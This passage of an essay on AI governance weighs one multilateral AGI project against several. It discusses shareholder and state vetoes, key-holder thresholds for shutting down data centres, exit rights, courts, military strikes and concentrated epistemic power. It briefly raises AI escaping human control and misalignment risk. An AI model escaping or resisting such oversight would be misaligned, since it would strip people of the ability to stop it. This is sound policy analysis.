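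Bostrom replies that shareholders would not have to restrain everyone by themselves. Both the company and the government would have to agree before a dangerous project went ahead, whereas a government running its own project would need nobody else's consent. He also expects rich and powerful shareholders to oppose a seizure that would cost them money. Data centres could be spread across several countries, whose governments could seize them if the United States broke its promises. Foreign governments could also hold keys to the American data centres. With nine key-holders, for example, the centres might run only while at least four approved, so any six could shut them down by withholding approval.

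The two vetoes help when a company and its government disagree, but not when they collude, which is one of the most likely routes to extreme concentration of power according to the estimates republished by nonplus. The company's veto is also weak when the company has rivals, as the Pentagon dispute showed. If there were only one AGI company, its refusal would be more effective, but the government would be more tempted to seize the company.

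Bostrom thinks property rights would protect foreign investors better than a treaty. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, but the US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. But in his own example, the United States took the Black Hills from the Sioux in the 1870s, in violation of a treaty, and the Supreme Court didn't award compensation until 1980. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land. Foreign shareholders might likewise win a large payment years after losing any say over AGI.

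### Limits written into the coalition's rules

A *narrow mandate* would state what the coalition may do and forbid everything else. The coalition could, for instance, test models and stop dangerous training, but not sell AI services, run military operations or police ordinary software. Forethought suggests limiting a central project's right to make money, buy political advertising, invest in the media or lobby. Exceptions for "defence" need particular care, because the same AI can find security flaws to fix or to exploit. A list of permitted uses, each with its own compute budget, would be easier to audit than a general promise to act defensively.

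*Exit rights* let members withdraw their support before the coalition becomes too strong. They are of little use if a departing country has to give up its chips and loses access to AI. But if it could take the latest weights, leaving would be an easy way to acquire a dangerous model. A reasonable compromise would let the country keep the data centres on its territory and the models already in public use, but keep it under the limits on new training for a few years.

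A *court* could hear complaints from members, outsiders and the coalition's own staff. It would need judges whom the coalition could not dismiss, access to secret records and a way to enforce its rulings. Agencies obeyed Judge Lin's order in the Anthropic case, but a coalition controlling superintelligence might not obey a court. The court could therefore hold one of the keys needed to renew the coalition's permission to run its most powerful models. A biased court could abuse that power, so its key should not control ordinary services.

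These limits work best together and early on. The end date forces members to reconsider the coalition, the option to leave gives them some bargaining power when they do, and the court can decide whether the coalition has exceeded its mandate. But each limit works only if the coalition respects it or someone else is strong enough to enforce it.

### Leaving states able to disable the shared body

Another proposal would therefore withhold some powers from the coalition. An international body would gather most of the chips used for frontier AI at a few monitored sites. It could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as developing safer AI and strengthening defences, and member states could impose a pause even if the body objected.

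The members would also hold off-switches, which perhaps 30% of the members could trigger by acting together. With 20 members, any six could stop a dangerous project. If each had an independent 50% chance of recognising the danger and acting, at least six would do so about 98% of the time. If each had an independent 10% chance of wanting to abuse the switches, the chance of at least six abusers would be about 1%. Blocs of allies would change both figures, but a threshold this low makes it hard for a majority to protect its own project.

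As a last resort, a state could destroy the sites with missiles. The body would build the sites far from cities to limit deaths from a strike. Unlike a vote or a court case, a strike does not depend on the body's cooperation, so it would remain possible even if someone had captured the body and blocked the off-switches. However, only a few countries could carry one out, and smaller members would have to rely on them.

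This threat could start the war it is supposed to prevent. The proposal describes how Russia, if it feared that American AI would make its nuclear weapons useless, might fire conventional missiles at data centres and then resort to limited nuclear strikes. The plan is to try trade restrictions, cyberattacks and sabotage first, and to announce in advance roughly what would trigger each step. The proposal also notes that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response. But a country might value its only source of superintelligence far more than any of those targets. A false alarm could also lead to an attack on a harmless project. The proposal's designer is unsure whether the strategy would do more good than harm.

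The strategy also works only while other states can still retaliate. Its designer expects that even the United States would need more than three to five years after AGI to gain a decisive military advantage. In Forethought's world government scenario, the project might disarm everyone else much sooner.

Peaceful forms of outside capacity would be safer, and could include some chip factories, independent testing laboratories and models slightly behind the best, all outside the coalition's control. They would help others detect abuse and deny the coalition supplies. Without any outside capacity to fear, the coalition would be hardest to hold to its promises. However, this capacity would also make it easier for someone to start a rival project.

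### Power over what people know

Limits on weapons and training runs would not stop a coalition from dominating in other ways. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative (over the stories they believe), authoritative and physical. It argues that some advanced AI systems are now a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Such systems already screen job applicants, approve loans and select the information people see. The argument is based on what AI does, so it does not require AI to be conscious or to have legal rights.

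Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors want power divided among many institutions, as in a federal country, with each of the four actors subject to checks. Their standard is a useful test for a coalition of governments. Nine members might control one another's armies perfectly while all their citizens got news, legal advice and political information from the same AI. To limit that power, people would need a choice of models, and journalists and researchers would need the right to study how those models influence users.

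Calling AI a separate actor could also hide who controls it. An AI that always obeys its board adds to the board's power without checking anyone. It becomes a check only if it can refuse some orders, as law-following AI would, and somebody still has to write the rules for when it refuses. The framework also assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, so it offers little guidance for a coalition that includes China.

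### Which disagreements turn on facts

Evidence could settle a good part of the argument over one project or several.

| Question | Answer that favours one multilateral project | Answer that favours several projects |
|---|---|---|
| How fast can a leader pull away? | Fast enough that one project will win anyway | Slowly enough for rivals to keep up |
| Can the leader manage without outside suppliers? | Yes, so outsiders would lose their leverage | No, so suppliers could still restrain it |
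| Can governments protect several developers from theft? | No | Yes |
| Can regulation prevent a reckless race? | No | Yes |
| Would China speed up if Western developers merged? | Not by much | Yes, by enough to cancel the benefit |

The speed of the leader matters most. Davidson thinks a leader could make three years' progress in four months, which is about nine times the normal pace. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate. If a leader kept that up for a year while a rival that started level continued at the old rate, the leader would finish almost 11 months of normal progress ahead. At nine times the old rate, it would be 32 months ahead after only four months. Rivals would probably accelerate too, so the real gap could be smaller. Regular public estimates of each developer's rate of progress would show which scenario was more likely,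 perhaps while governments still had time to change course.

Bostrom's model depends on whether the US government would respect foreign investors' rights when AGI was at stake. Nobody can test that in advance, but how the government treats foreign customers and shareholders in the meantime will give some indication.

Other disagreements are about values and how to trade off risks. Someone who thinks AI is likely to escape human control may accept a monopoly to gain time, while someone who fears dictatorship more may accept a faster race. Forethought's case against merging Western developers partly reflects its view that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%, which it says is lower than many others believe.
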